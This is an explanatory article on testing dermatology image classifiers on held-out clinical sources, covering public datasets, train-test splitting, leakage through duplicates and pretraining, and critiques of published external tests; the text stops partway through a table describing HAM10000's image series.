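# Testing skin image classifiers on clinical sources held out of training

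## Skin image classifiers, their datasets and the idea of a new source

A skin image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture of skin and outputs a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. The list might include melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and nevus (a mole). Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts the network's numerical settings until its outputs match the diagnoses attached to a large collection of pictures. Researchers build these classifiers to help doctors decide which lesions to biopsy and to offer some guidance where dermatologists are scarce.

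Most skin image classifiers learn from images from a few hospitals, clinics and websites. A classifier can do well on new patients from those sources but badly on patients from elsewhere, so it needs to be tested on each group separately.

### What goes in and what comes out

A skin image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. Their network turned these into 114 scores, one per skin condition, and a last step called softmax rescaled the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A user can take the most probable condition as the answer, or add up the probabilities of the cancers and flag the lesion when the sum passes a threshold.

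Skin image classifiers vary considerably in design. Chiou, Omiye and colleagues compared four published classifiers in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*. ADAE pools the outputs of 90 networks, some of which take the patient's age and sex as well as the image, and returns a single prediction for melanoma. The HCI model divides its probability among seven categories. ModelDerm first locates a lesion in the image and then chooses among 184 diseases; its malignancy score is the sum of the outputs for cancers plus a fifth of those for precancerous conditions. DeepDerm sorts images into 836 categories, which can be grouped into nine or three. Because the list of categories is fixed, a classifier with seven outputs must divide all its probability among those seven, even when the image shows psoriasis and psoriasis is not one of them.

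ADAE and the HCI model take dermoscopic images as input, ModelDerm takes clinical photographs, and DeepDerm takes both. A dermoscopic image comes from a dermatoscope, which combines a magnifying lens with polarised light to reduce reflection from the skin's surface (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024, *BCN20000*). Older dermatoscopes lack polarised light and need a fluid between the lens and the skin. Reducing the glare makes structures below the surface visible. Handheld devices like those Yilmaz, Yasar and colleagues (2024) used for *DERM12345* magnify up to ten times, and computer-attached systems up to 140 times. One lesion usually fills most of a dermoscopic image.

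A clinical photograph is an ordinary camera or phone picture. It shows the surface of the skin, including glare, and whatever surrounds the lesion. Its appearance depends on the room's lighting and the photographer's distance, which Chiou and colleagues fixed at 15 and 30 centimetres but most collections do not control.

### The datasets that recur

Public research relies on a few image collections. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes the best known, which comes from a university clinic in Vienna and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland. Its images span 20 years, and the oldest are scanned slides. Image counts overstate the number of cases. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) counted 7,470 lesions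 in HAM10000's 10,015 images. The preprint of *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) gave 19,424 images for the Barcelona dataset of that name, while the final paper gives 18,946.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) gathers images from clinical centres in many countries. Its archive includes other datasets, among them HAM10000 and BCN20000, and has grown so fast that "trained on ISIC" means little without a date. Tschandl and colleagues found 13,786 dermoscopic images there in February 2018. Kurtansky, one of the archive's administrators, said in the talk *From Principles to Practice* that by 2025 it held 549,575 public images of several types, or 1.2 million images including those still under embargo. *IMA++* (2025) reports more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images in the archive.

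Most of the smaller collections were built to address a criticism of the larger ones. Pacheco, Lima and colleagues (2020), in *PAD-UFES-20*, collected phone pictures through a free treatment programme in eleven Brazilian towns, for use in places without dermatoscopes. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built DDI to compare AI performance on light and dark skin, with a biopsy result for every picture. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, built SCIN by recruiting people who were searching the web for their symptoms, many of whom had not yet seen a doctor. Derm7pt, which is older, pairs dermoscopic and clinical images from a teaching atlas. *DermDiff* (2025) gives the image counts, and *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures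 in Dermoscopy Images* (2010) traces the atlas to three university hospitals in Italy and Austria.

| Dataset | Origin | Image type | Size | Confirmation of diagnosis | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Vienna, Austria; Queensland, Australia | Dermoscopic | 10,015 images | Pathology for 53.3%; otherwise follow-up, expert consensus or confocal microscopy | Tschandl and colleagues |
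| BCN20000 | Hospital Clínic, Barcelona, Spain | Dermoscopic | 18,946 images, 5,583 lesions | Pathology for all cancers; pathology, confocal microscopy or two dermatologists for benign lesions | Hernández-Pérez and colleagues |
| ISIC archive | Clinical centres in many countries | Dermoscopic, clinical, total-body, confocal | 549,575 public images (2025) | Varies by contributor | Kurtansky |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Espírito Santo, Brazil | Clinical (phone) | 2,298 images, 1,641 lesions | Biopsy for all cancers and 58.4% of lesions overall; otherwise dermatologists' consensus | Pacheco and colleagues |
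| Derm7pt | Naples and Florence, Italy; Graz, Austria | Dermoscopic and clinical | 1,011 of each | Biopsy for suspicious lesions, follow-up for others; shares unknown | *DermDiff*; *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures in Dermoscopy Images* |
| PH2 | Portugal | Dermoscopic | 200 images | Pathology for 20.5%, including all 40 melanomas | Tschandl and colleagues |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Two online atlases | Clinical | 16,577 images | The atlases' own labels, with no known biopsy | Groh and colleagues |
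| DDI | Stanford clinics, US | Clinical | 656 images | Biopsy for all | Daneshjou and colleagues |
| SCIN | Internet users, US | Clinical (phone) | 10,408 images, 5,033 contributions | One to three dermatologists, from the images and any self-reported details | Ward and colleagues |
| MIDAS | Stanford and Cleveland Clinic, US | Dermoscopic and clinical | 3,830 images, 1,290 lesions | Biopsy for 1,046 lesions; two dermatologists for the other 244 | Chiou and colleagues |

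The way diagnoses are confirmed also affects which lesions enter a dataset. Pathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, is the most trusted method. But doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a dataset that requires biopsy consists of lesions that someone found suspicious. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in DDI. Datasets that allow diagnosis by eye also include easy cases, but some of their labels are wrong. When Groh and colleagues had a dermatologist check 504 pictures from Fitzpatrick17k, 3.4% had a wrong label and only 69% clearly showed the labelled condition.

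### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled pictures into three sets. The computer fits the network's settings to the training set. The validation set guides other choices, such as when to stop training and which version to keep. The test set should be used only once, to score the finished model. For their baseline networks, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues used 75% of the pictures for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing, and stopped training early if 20 passes through the data brought no improvement. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which describes a recent model pretrained on a broad image collection and adapted to particular tasks, uses 60%, 20% and 20% for both HAM10000 and BCN20000.

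A test score is meant to predict how a model will do on later cases. This prediction assumes that training, test and later cases are all independent draws from the same distribution. If they are, the share of correct answers on the test set estimates the share to expect in future, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. Randomly splitting one hospital's images into training and test sets almost guarantees that the assumption holds between those sets, although two images of the same mole can end up in different sets, which is a form of leakage. A random split does not make the assumption hold for images from another hospital.

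BCN20000 places every lesion that fits none of its eight categories, including scars and inflamed skin, in the official test set. This deliberately breaks the assumption that test images belong only to categories seen in training.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a classifier processes 100 lesions, 10 malignant and 90 benign. At its chosen threshold, it flags 8 of the malignant lesions and 27 of the benign ones.

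- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags: 8/10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it leaves alone: 63/90, or 70%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average, over diagnoses, of the share of cases that it classifies correctly. With two classes that is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 75%.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one. There are 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs; if the malignant lesion has the higher score in 765 of them, the AUROC is 0.85.

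Plain accuracy for these counts is 71%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy, on which that program would score 50%. The problem is worse with many classes. Nevi make up 6,705 of HAM10000's 10,015 images, so a program that always answered "nevus" would have a plain accuracy of 67% and a balanced accuracy of about 14%.

Unlike the other three metrics, AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The counts above are compatible with any AUROC from 0.56 to 0.94, depending on how the scores are distributed on each side of the threshold. A classifier can therefore rank lesions well and still miss most cancers because its threshold was set using another hospital's patients.

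### Three ways for a distribution to shift

Write x for an image and y for its diagnosis. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability that a case from some source consists of that image with that diagnosis, and it factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(y) is the disease mix, the share of each diagnosis among the cases. The distribution of pictures is p(x|y) for a given disease and p(x) regardless of disease, and p(y|x) is the probability of each diagnosis given the picture. A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution p(x,y) between training and test data.

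The disease mix, p(y), can differ sharply between sources, even within HAM10000. One of its Vienna series comes from a monitoring programme for high-risk patients with many moles, and 94% of its images are nevi and 0.6% are melanomas. In the Queensland images, 36% are nevi and 15% are melanomas. SCIN differs even more, with tumours of all kinds, including benign ones, making up less than 5% of the dataset, and rashes, infections and contact dermatitis making up over 70%.

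A change in disease mix alone can change the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example above, 8 of the 35 flagged lesions are malignant, or 23%. If 50 of the 100 lesions had been malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 40 malignant lesions out of 55 flagged, or 73%.

The appearance of a disease, p(x|y), varies with skin colour, as Groh and colleagues point out, and redness is hard to capture in photographs of dark skin. For 25 of its 114 conditions, Fitzpatrick17k has no images of the darkest of the six skin types on the standard Fitzpatrick scale. The skin around a lesion also affects the image. Tschandl and colleagues describe the Queensland patients as having severe chronic sun damage, with dark spots and widened vessels that often show around the lesion being examined.

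**How labels are assigned, p(y|x).** Datasets can label the same disease differently. Bowen's disease is an early squamous cell carcinoma confined to the top layer of the skin. In HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues grouped it with actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage that can turn into cancer. In PAD-UFES-20, Pacheco and colleagues grouped it with squamous cell carcinoma. A classifier that had learned the first convention perfectly would therefore be scored as wrong under the second. Actinic keratosis is also classed inconsistently. Of the four classifiers in the MIDAS study, ADAE and ModelDerm treat it as benign, while the HCI model and DeepDerm treat it as malignant. Attempts to merge datasets have the same problem. *BenchMD* (2023) uses five common labels for HAM10000, BCN20000 and PAD-UFES-20, but its "other diseases" class includes benign keratosis-like lesions from HAM10000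 and none from BCN20000.

The three shifts are less separate than their notation implies, because a change in the prevalence of melanoma also changes p(y|x). For example, a clinic might see only melanomas and nevi, and a melanoma might be three times as likely as a nevus to produce a certain image. The probability of melanoma given that image is then 25% if one lesion in ten is a melanoma and 75% if half are. The labelling rule and the appearance of melanomas are the same in both cases. The term "shift in how labels are assigned" is best kept for cases where the labelling rule or the method of confirmation differs.

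How two hospitals differ also depends on how coarse the labels are. Suppose one hospital's cancers are mostly basal cell carcinomas, a common and slow-growing type, and another's are mostly melanomas. This is a difference in disease mix if y is the exact diagnosis, but if y is only "malignant" or "benign", it becomes a difference in how malignant lesions look. Sensitivity can then fall at a new hospital even if each type of cancer looks the same there.

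### New patients and new sources

A source is the hospital, clinic network, registry, website or dataset from which a group of images comes. Testing on new patients from a source that supplied training images leaves p(x,y), the joint distribution of images and diagnoses, unchanged apart from chance and the passage of time. Such a test can show that a model has merely memorised its training cases. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. The test is poor at detecting shortcuts because the new patients' images will usually contain the same features.

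A held-out source is one that provided no images for training, tuning or selecting the model. The joint distribution of images and labels, p(x,y), can change in a new source, and its parts tend to change together. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, lists institution, camera, disease prevalence, referral threshold and confirmation method among the factors that vary between image datasets. Because these factors can change together, the test is closer to what happens when a hospital buys a classifier, but a poor score is harder to explain.

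Groh and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Fitzpatrick17k. In one, they drew 3,826 test pictures at random from the whole collection and trained on the other 12,751. In another, they trained on the 12,672 pictures from one atlas, DermaAmin, and tested on the 3,905 from the other, Atlas Dermatologico. The training sets are almost the same size, so the tests differ mainly in where the pictures came from. However, only the random test could have pictures of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

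A dataset's name does not always show whether its source is new to a model. A model trained on the ISIC archive, for example, may well have trained on HAM10000. In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) compared 30 public datasets totalling 1.1 million images. They found several pairs so similar that they think many tests published as external may in effect be internal. A dataset that shares no images with a model's training data can still come from the same institution. DDI comes from Stanford's clinics, and Daneshjou and colleagues report that DeepDerm's training data included two collections from Stanford's hospital.

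## How images are divided into training and test sets, and how test images leak into training

Developers can split a dataset by image file, lesion, patient or source, keeping each one entirely in either the training set or the test set. A test score measures performance on new patients only if no patient has images in both sets, and the same is true for lesions and sources.

### Splits by image, lesion, patient and source

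A split by image randomly assigns each file to the training set or the test set. This guarantees only that no file is in both sets. Doctors often photograph a lesion more than once, from another angle or at another magnification, so one picture of a lesion can be in the training set and another in the test set. For example, *ISIC_0014865* and *ISIC_0011650* in the ISIC Archive have the same lesion identifier and the same patient identifier. Both show an actinic keratosis on the cheek of a woman of about 45. A network trained on one picture could classify the other correctly by recognising the lesion, which would be little evidence of how well it classifies lesions on other patients.

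Splitting by lesion keeps all images of a lesion in the same set, but images of the patient's other lesions can still end up in the other set. These images share the patient's skin colour and sun damage, and often the camera and the visit. Splitting by patient prevents this, but the training and test sets can still share whatever the patients of one clinic have in common unless the images are split by source.

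| Unit of the split | What cannot be on both sides | What still can |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The same file | Other pictures of the same lesion |
| Lesion | Pictures of the same lesion | Other lesions of the same patient |
| Patient | Pictures of the same patient | The clinic's cameras, disease mix and labelling habits |
| Source | Pictures filed under the same source | Copies filed under two sources; patients or institutions that two sources share |

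Splitting images by source usually separates patients and lesions too, because most patients attend one clinic. If two collections contain the same pictures, however, a split by source can leak more test images into training than a careful split by lesion within one hospital.

HAM10000 images have lesion identifiers, but the archive's record for one of them, *ISIC_0025427*, has no patient identifier. Researchers who rely on such records can split the dataset by lesion but not by patient. This is a weakness because some images come from a programme that monitors people with many moles, so different lesions from one person could end up in both the training and test sets. *EnsembleSkinNet* (Cherukuri and Vara Prasad, 2025) reports a split by lesion and patient using the columns lesion_id and image_id. But image_id only identifies individual images, so it cannot show which ones come from the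 same person.

A grouped split keeps related images together. The steps are:

1. Decide what has to be new at test time: the lesion, the patient or the source.
2. Link every two images that share an identifier at that level, and every two that a duplicate search shows to be the same picture.
3. Merge the linked images into groups. If image A is linked to B and B to C, all three form one group, even if A and C have no identifier in common.
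4. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and test until each set has roughly its intended share of images. Doing this separately for each diagnosis keeps the disease mix similar, though only approximately when one patient has several diagnoses.
5. Confirm that no identifier occurs in two sets.
6. Only then create rotated, recoloured or cropped copies to enlarge the training set. Copies made earlier could carry a test image into training.

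When images are grouped by source, there may be only two or three groups to divide between training and test sets. Researchers then usually choose a specific source to hold out, or hold out each source in turn (leave-one-source-out).

### How much a split by image leaks: DermaMNIST

In HAM10000, Abhishek and colleagues found that 1,956 of the 7,470 lesions have two or more images. The other 5,514 have one each, so 4,501 of the 10,015 images, or 45%, show a lesion that also appears in at least one other image.

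DermaMNIST, part of the MedMNIST collection, is a version of HAM10000 shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels for quick experiments. Its makers split it by image rather than by lesion, with 7,007 images for training, 1,003 for validation and 2,005 for testing. Abhishek and colleagues got the lists of file names from DermaMNIST's makers and matched them to HAM10000's lesion identifiers. They found 641 lesions with pictures in both the training set and the test set.

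That is almost exactly what chance predicts. Suppose a lesion has n images and each goes to training with probability 0.7, to validation with 0.1 and to test with 0.2. The probability that none of its images is in training is 0.3ⁿ, and the probability that none is in the test set is 0.8ⁿ. Both happen when all n are in validation, with probability 0.1ⁿ. The probability that the lesion is in both training and test is therefore

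1 − 0.3ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ + 0.1ⁿ

which is 28% for a lesion with two images and 46% for one with three. Added up over all the lesions in HAM10000, this gives about 651. Anyone who splits HAM10000 by image in these proportions should expect a leak of about the same size.

Abhishek and colleagues corrected the split by moving images of the affected lesions into the training set, which grew to 8,215 images while the test set shrank to 1,227. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, then rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, and its AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946, even though the model could no longer benefit from having seen the test lesions in training.

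Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two results, because both the training images and the test images changed, so the comparison does not show that leakage is harmless. Most of the lesions that the correction removed from the test set had been photographed several times. If doctors take more pictures of puzzling lesions, the remaining test cases were easier, although nobody has checked this. The share of each diagnosis stayed about the same, so a change in disease mix is unlikely to explain the results. To measure the effect of leakage itself, researchers would need to train two models on the same number of images, one with other photos of the test lesions and one without, and test both on the same images.

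The same network reached only 67.6% when Abhishek and colleagues trained it on all of HAM10000 and tested it on the 1,511 separate test images of the 2018 ISIC challenge, a public competition in skin image analysis. The fall from 82.5% cannot be used to estimate the effect of the leak either, because the organisers say they deliberately included test data unlike the training set.

*Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) still uses this pair of datasets, splitting HAM10000 by lesion and using the 1,511 challenge images as its external test. The challenge year alone does not identify such a test set, because the 2018 challenge had two other tasks whose test images, according to the ISIC Archive, came from HAM10000.

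Lesion identifiers can also be wrong. Abhishek and colleagues looked for pictures in HAM10000 that show the same lesion under different identifiers. They used software called fastdup to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking images, and to rank all pairs by similarity. A person then inspected the top 1,000 pairs, leaving out those already known to show the same lesion. They found 18 mislabelled pairs, five of which had one image in DermaMNIST's training set and the other in its test set. HAM10000's identifiers are therefore nearly complete, and grouping images by them removes almost all of the leakage between pictures of the same lesion.

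### When two sources contain the same images

The ISIC challenges have released a new dataset in most years, and researchers often treat each one as separate. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) cites Abhishek's count of the images shared among the 2016 to 2018 datasets for outlining lesions. It found that 1,940 images appear in at least two of the three datasets and 706 appear in all three. The 2016 training set has 900 images, so more than three quarters of it reappeared in both later years.

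The diagnosis datasets overlap as well. In *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022) examined the releases from 2016 to 2020 and found duplicates within years, between years, and between training and test sets. The five training sets list 71,372 images, of which they removed 14,310, about a fifth, as duplicates. They also surveyed 35 prominent papers that used ISIC data and found that 22 combined several datasets, but only five of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates. A model trained on one year's release and tested on another's may well be tested on some of its own training images.

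Gröger and colleagues audited public datasets with a framework called SkinMap. They trained several networks, some on images alone and some on images with short captions, and combined them to embed every image in a shared space. They then measured the distances between whole datasets in that space. One of the closest pairs is the 2017 ISIC challenge dataset and the collection of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Another is Fitzpatrick17k and SkinCAP, a set of skin images with written descriptions. Derm1M, a large general-purpose collection, forms two more of the closest pairs, one with SkinCAP and one with images from PubMed.

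This method compares whole datasets and does not match individual images. Datasets from two clinics with the same type of dermatoscope and similar patients could be close together without sharing any images. Two large datasets could share a few hundred images and still be far apart, because the rest would outweigh them. A short distance is a reason to search for shared images, but a long distance does not rule them out.

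Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, matched SkinCAP's captions to pictures from Fitzpatrick17k, which was possible only because the two datasets share pictures. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other may therefore have seen some of the test images in training, even though the test would be called "external". Gröger and colleagues point to a shared institutional origin for the 2017 challenge and Memorial Sloan Kettering images. That alone would make training on one and testing on the other an in-domain test, even if no image appears in both.

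### The two atlases of Fitzpatrick17k

Groh and colleagues' tests on Fitzpatrick17k seem to offer a simple comparison between splitting images at random and holding out a whole source. Guessing among the 114 conditions would be right 0.9% of the time. Their network was right 20.2% of the time on the random holdout, 27.4% when they trained it on DermaAmin and tested it on Atlas Dermatologico, and 11.4% when they swapped the atlases. The 27.4% result is odd because it suggests that the model did better on an atlas it had never seen than on a random sample from both.

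The small training set can explain much of the low accuracy on DermaAmin, 11.4%. The model tested on DermaAmin trained on only 3,905 images, while the one tested on Atlas Dermatologico trained on 12,672. Groh and colleagues also trained models on pictures of certain skin types from both atlases and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 7.7% with 2,168 training images and 13.4% with 6,089. The DermaAmin result falls between the two, about where it would be expected if the atlas made no difference. The comparison is rough because these runs also changed the skin types. Training set size cannot explain why 27.4% is higher than 20.2%, because those two models trained on almost the same number of images.

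Duplicates across the atlases might explain it. If 1,000 pictures in Atlas Dermatologico had a copy in DermaAmin, holding out Atlas Dermatologico would leave 1,000 of the 3,905 test images (26%) with a copy in the training set. Holding out DermaAmin would leave 1,000 of 12,672 (8%). The random split would leave only about 355 of 3,826 (9%), because both pictures in many of the pairs would land in the same set. Copies between atlases would therefore raise the 27.4% result far more than the other two. Copies within one atlas would raise only the random split's result, because only that split can separate them.

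Fitzpatrick17k contains many duplicates. Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as copies. The copies differ in cropping, flash or resolution, and some are mirror images. These counts cover the whole dataset and do not show how many pairs contain images from different atlases.

The third explanation is the choice of training epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Groh and colleagues had no separate validation set, and they reported accuracy for the epoch with the lowest loss on the holdout itself, so the test images influenced which model they selected. This probably raised all three scores somewhat, but there is no obvious reason it would raise the score for one atlas more than for the other.

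Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and pictures that do not show skin, which left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. They then repeated the experiments with proper validation sets:

| Test set | Training images, Groh and colleagues | Accuracy | Training images, Abhishek and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | 12,751 | 20.2% | 7,975 | 24.1% |
| Atlas Dermatologico | 12,672 | 27.4% | 6,129 | 16.6% |
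| DermaAmin | 3,905 | 11.4% | 2,175 | 5.2% |
| Images a dermatologist judged clearly diagnostic | 16,229 | 26.7% | 10,060 | 4.7% |

Both source-level scores are now below the random one, as one would expect if copies between the atlases had inflated the 27.4%. The new order does not prove this, because the repeat also changed the size of the training sets, the length of training and the method of choosing the model. Abhishek and colleagues advise against direct comparison with the 2021 figures. The order does not seem to depend much on the choice of settings. When they applied the settings tuned for one test set to the others, the random holdout always scored highest and DermaAmin lowest of the three.

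The repeat also gives better evidence of a source effect than the original did. A model trained on 935 pictures of dark skin from the cleaned dataset scored 12.1% on lighter skin. The model tested on DermaAmin scored 5.2% even though it trained on 2,175 pictures, so a small training set cannot be the whole reason for its low score.

Two features of the repeat remain puzzling. The two atlas experiments each use 9,227 images, 2,167 fewer than the cleaned dataset contains. Accuracy on the images that a dermatologist had judged clearly diagnostic also fell from 26.7% to 4.7%, although these should be among the easiest to classify. Abhishek and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of duplicates, but the score on the random holdout rose after the same cleaning. Neither version of the experiment gives a reliable estimate of the generalisation gap. The 27.4% in particular should not count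 as evidence that a new source is no harder than a familiar one.

### Two recent "external" tests

Cherukuri and Vara Prasad trained EnsembleSkinNet, which pools the outputs of four networks, on HAM10000 and reported 98.32% accuracy on that dataset. They then tested it on 2,357 dermoscopic images from what they call the ISIC 2020 Challenge dataset and reported 96.84%. That drop of 1.5 points would be remarkably small if the images came from a new source.

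The number of images does not match ISIC 2020, which has 33,126 training images and 10,982 test images by the count of Cassidy and colleagues. A set of exactly 2,357 ISIC images circulates separately. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving skin cancer classification using deep neural networks* calls it "Skin Cancer ISIC" and lists nine classes. *Skin cancer classification based on an optimized convolutional neural network* gives the same number and classes but attributes the images to ISIC's 2017 release. The description of a re-hosted copy, *Skin Cancer ISIC.zip* (2024), mentions ISIC but no year or hospital.

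Cherukuri and Vara Prasad probably tested their model on this set, but the only evidence is the matching count. Their data statement links only to HAM10000. Another problem, if it is the same set, is that one of its nine classes is squamous cell carcinoma, for which a model with HAM10000's seven categories has no output. The model could reach 96.84% accuracy only if someone had dropped or relabelled most of those images, or if there were very few of them.

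These documents don't establish whether the 2,357 images overlap with HAM10000. Even a test on the real ISIC 2020 data would not have been wholly out-of-domain. Cassidy and colleagues note that HAM10000 makes up a large part of the ISIC datasets from 2018 to 2020. ISIC (2020) lists the Medical University of Vienna and the University of Queensland among its six contributing institutions, and HAM10000 comes mainly from those two universities, according to the ISIC Archive. The reported 96.84% was measured on images of unknown origin, so it cannot show that the model works at new hospitals.

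In *DermaCalibra*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian phone pictures. The model uses the image and 81 numbers about the patient, which cover details such as age, family history and whether the lesion itches or bleeds. Its balanced accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 was 84.2%. They then tested it, without retraining, on 20 images from a hospital in Changzhou, China, and on two other sets that they call synthetic.

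The "synthetic" sets combine real images with partly synthetic patient data. One set has 2,000 images from HAM10000 plus 628 squamous cell carcinomas from ISIC 2019, and the other has 5,000 images from ISIC 2019. HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 record little beyond age, sex and body site, which supplied 18 of the 81 numbers in the patient data. Wang and colleagues filled in the other 63 by sampling from the distributions in PAD-UFES-20 or by inserting typical values. Balanced accuracy was 78.3% on the first set and 71.6% on the second.

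The images come from held-out sources, but most of the patient data was generated to resemble the training source. How much this matters depends on whether Wang and colleagues sampled the values separately for each diagnosis. If they did, a melanoma image would have received the typical history of a melanoma patient, and the model could have inferred the diagnosis from it. If they sampled without regard to diagnosis, the invented symptoms carry no information about the case and may even have lowered the score. Their description, "sampling from PAD-UFES-20's statistical distributions", fits both methods. They acknowledge that the invented data may mirror the training environment. Testing the images alone, with the patient data set to "unknown", would have avoided the problem.

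The two sets are also not fully independent tests, since both rely on ISIC data and the first includes cases from the dataset on which the second is based. The only new hospital is in Changzhou, where balanced accuracy was 91.7%, higher than on the training source. This result means little because the set has only 20 images, with one melanoma and one actinic keratosis that each determine a sixth of the score. If the model had also missed the melanoma, its balanced accuracy would have been 75%.

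The baseline for these comparisons, 84.2%, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they shuffled the PAD-UFES-20 images and then divided them by diagnosis, and they note that one of their splits may have the same patients or lesions in both the training and test sets, "potentially inflating metrics". If the baseline is too high, the gap between the PAD-UFES-20 images and the others is smaller than it appears.

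### Test images in the pretraining data

Test images can also leak into a model during pretraining, before anyone has split a dataset. Most classifiers start from a network that someone else has pretrained. For a long time, the pretraining data was usually ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Groh and colleagues used it too. Foundation models such as PanDerm are instead pretrained on large collections of medical or skin images, some of which come from websites and journal articles.

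Public test sets often come from the same places as training images. The images in Fitzpatrick17k came from two open websites, so a program that gathers skin images from the web could collect them there too. Other datasets, such as SkinCAP, redistribute them. Gröger and colleagues found Derm1M very close to SkinCAP. If the two share images, pretraining on Derm1M may have exposed a model to part of Fitzpatrick17k even though its developers never downloaded that dataset. Abhishek and colleagues also cite several image-text models whose developers openly used Fitzpatrick17k for training or evaluation.

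Leakage through pretraining is worse when the model sees captions as well as images, because a caption in an atlas or article often names the disease and can teach the model the diagnosis. Pretraining on images alone teaches the model what the test pictures look like but not their diagnoses. In both cases, the source no longer meets the definition of a held-out source.

To avoid this leak, Gröger and colleagues excluded two datasets, DDI and PAD-UFES-20, from the pretraining of their own networks and used them only for testing. This works if no other collection in the pretraining data contains copies of images from these two. When a developer does not publish the list of pretraining data, outsiders cannot check whether it includes the test images. The safest test images are then those that a clinic took after the pretraining data was complete or that have never left the hospital.

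### How to check for leakage

No single check finds every kind of overlap. The following order starts with the cheapest:

1. **Compare identifiers.** Look for image names, lesion identifiers and patient identifiers that occur on both sides. ISIC keeps the same image name across its releases, so Abhishek was able to find the overlap between the 2016 and 2018 challenges from file names alone. The check fails when a dataset drops or changes the names, as DermaMNIST does. Copies from third parties deserve particular suspicion. The user marmal88, in *skin_cancer*, offers a ready-divided copy of HAM10000 with 13,354 rows, although the original has 10,015 images. Unless the copy includes pictures from elsewhere, at least 3,339 rows are repeats.

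2. **Compare file hashes.** A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so this check quickly finds exact copies under different names. But resizing a picture, or merely saving it again in a compressed format, changes the hash. Fitzpatrick17k uses hashes as file names and every one is different, so the check would find none of its duplicates.

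3. **Compare embeddings, then look at the pictures.** This finds cropped, resized and mirrored copies. It also flags pictures that merely look alike, so a person has to inspect the closest pairs. The right cut-off depends on the images. In Fitzpatrick17k, 98% of the pairs above 0.95 were true copies, and only 93 of the 1,425 had conflicting diagnoses. Between 0.90 and 0.95, nearly half of the pairs have conflicting diagnoses, which suggests that many of them are different pictures. Dermoscopic images are harder still, because they show little besides the lesion. Among the pairs in HAM10000 that ranked 301st to 400th in similarity, 44 had different lesion identifiers, and only three of those turned out to show the same lesion.

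4. **Trace the institutions.** List the hospitals, practices and websites behind every dataset used for pretraining, training, tuning and testing, with the years in which they took the pictures. This is the only check that reveals a common source when no image occurs twice, as when a model trained on HAM10000 takes its test from other pictures of the same Vienna clinic. It takes more work than the others, because the name of a dataset may conceal several institutions and a re-hosted copy may name none.

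If a check finds overlap, the simplest remedy is to remove the affected images from the test set and score the model again without retraining it. Researchers should publish both scores. Removing images can also change the difficulty of the test, as happened with DermaMNIST, so the difference between the two scores may not be due to the leak alone. If the test set comes from an institution that also supplied training images, the score is still in-domain even after duplicates are removed.

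## How clinical sources differ, and how a classifier can learn the source instead of the disease

A clinic's equipment, patients and habits leave traces in its images. If one clinic's images contain far more melanomas than another's, a classifier can raise its score by recognising the clinic, regardless of how the lesion looks. A test on a new source may not reveal this, depending on which traces differ there.

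### What varies between sources

A lot can vary even within one dataset. Tschandl and colleagues put HAM10000 together from four series of images:

| Series | Equipment | Images | Melanomas | Moles | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice | Two handheld dermatoscopes, with gel or alcohol on the skin | 2,259 | 342 | 803 | 100% |
| Vienna, film slides | Film camera with fluid on the skin; slides scanned later | 439 | 67 | 350 | 100% |
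| Vienna, current database | Mainly one digital dermatoscope camera, from 2005 | 3,363 | 680 | 1,832 | 77.1% |
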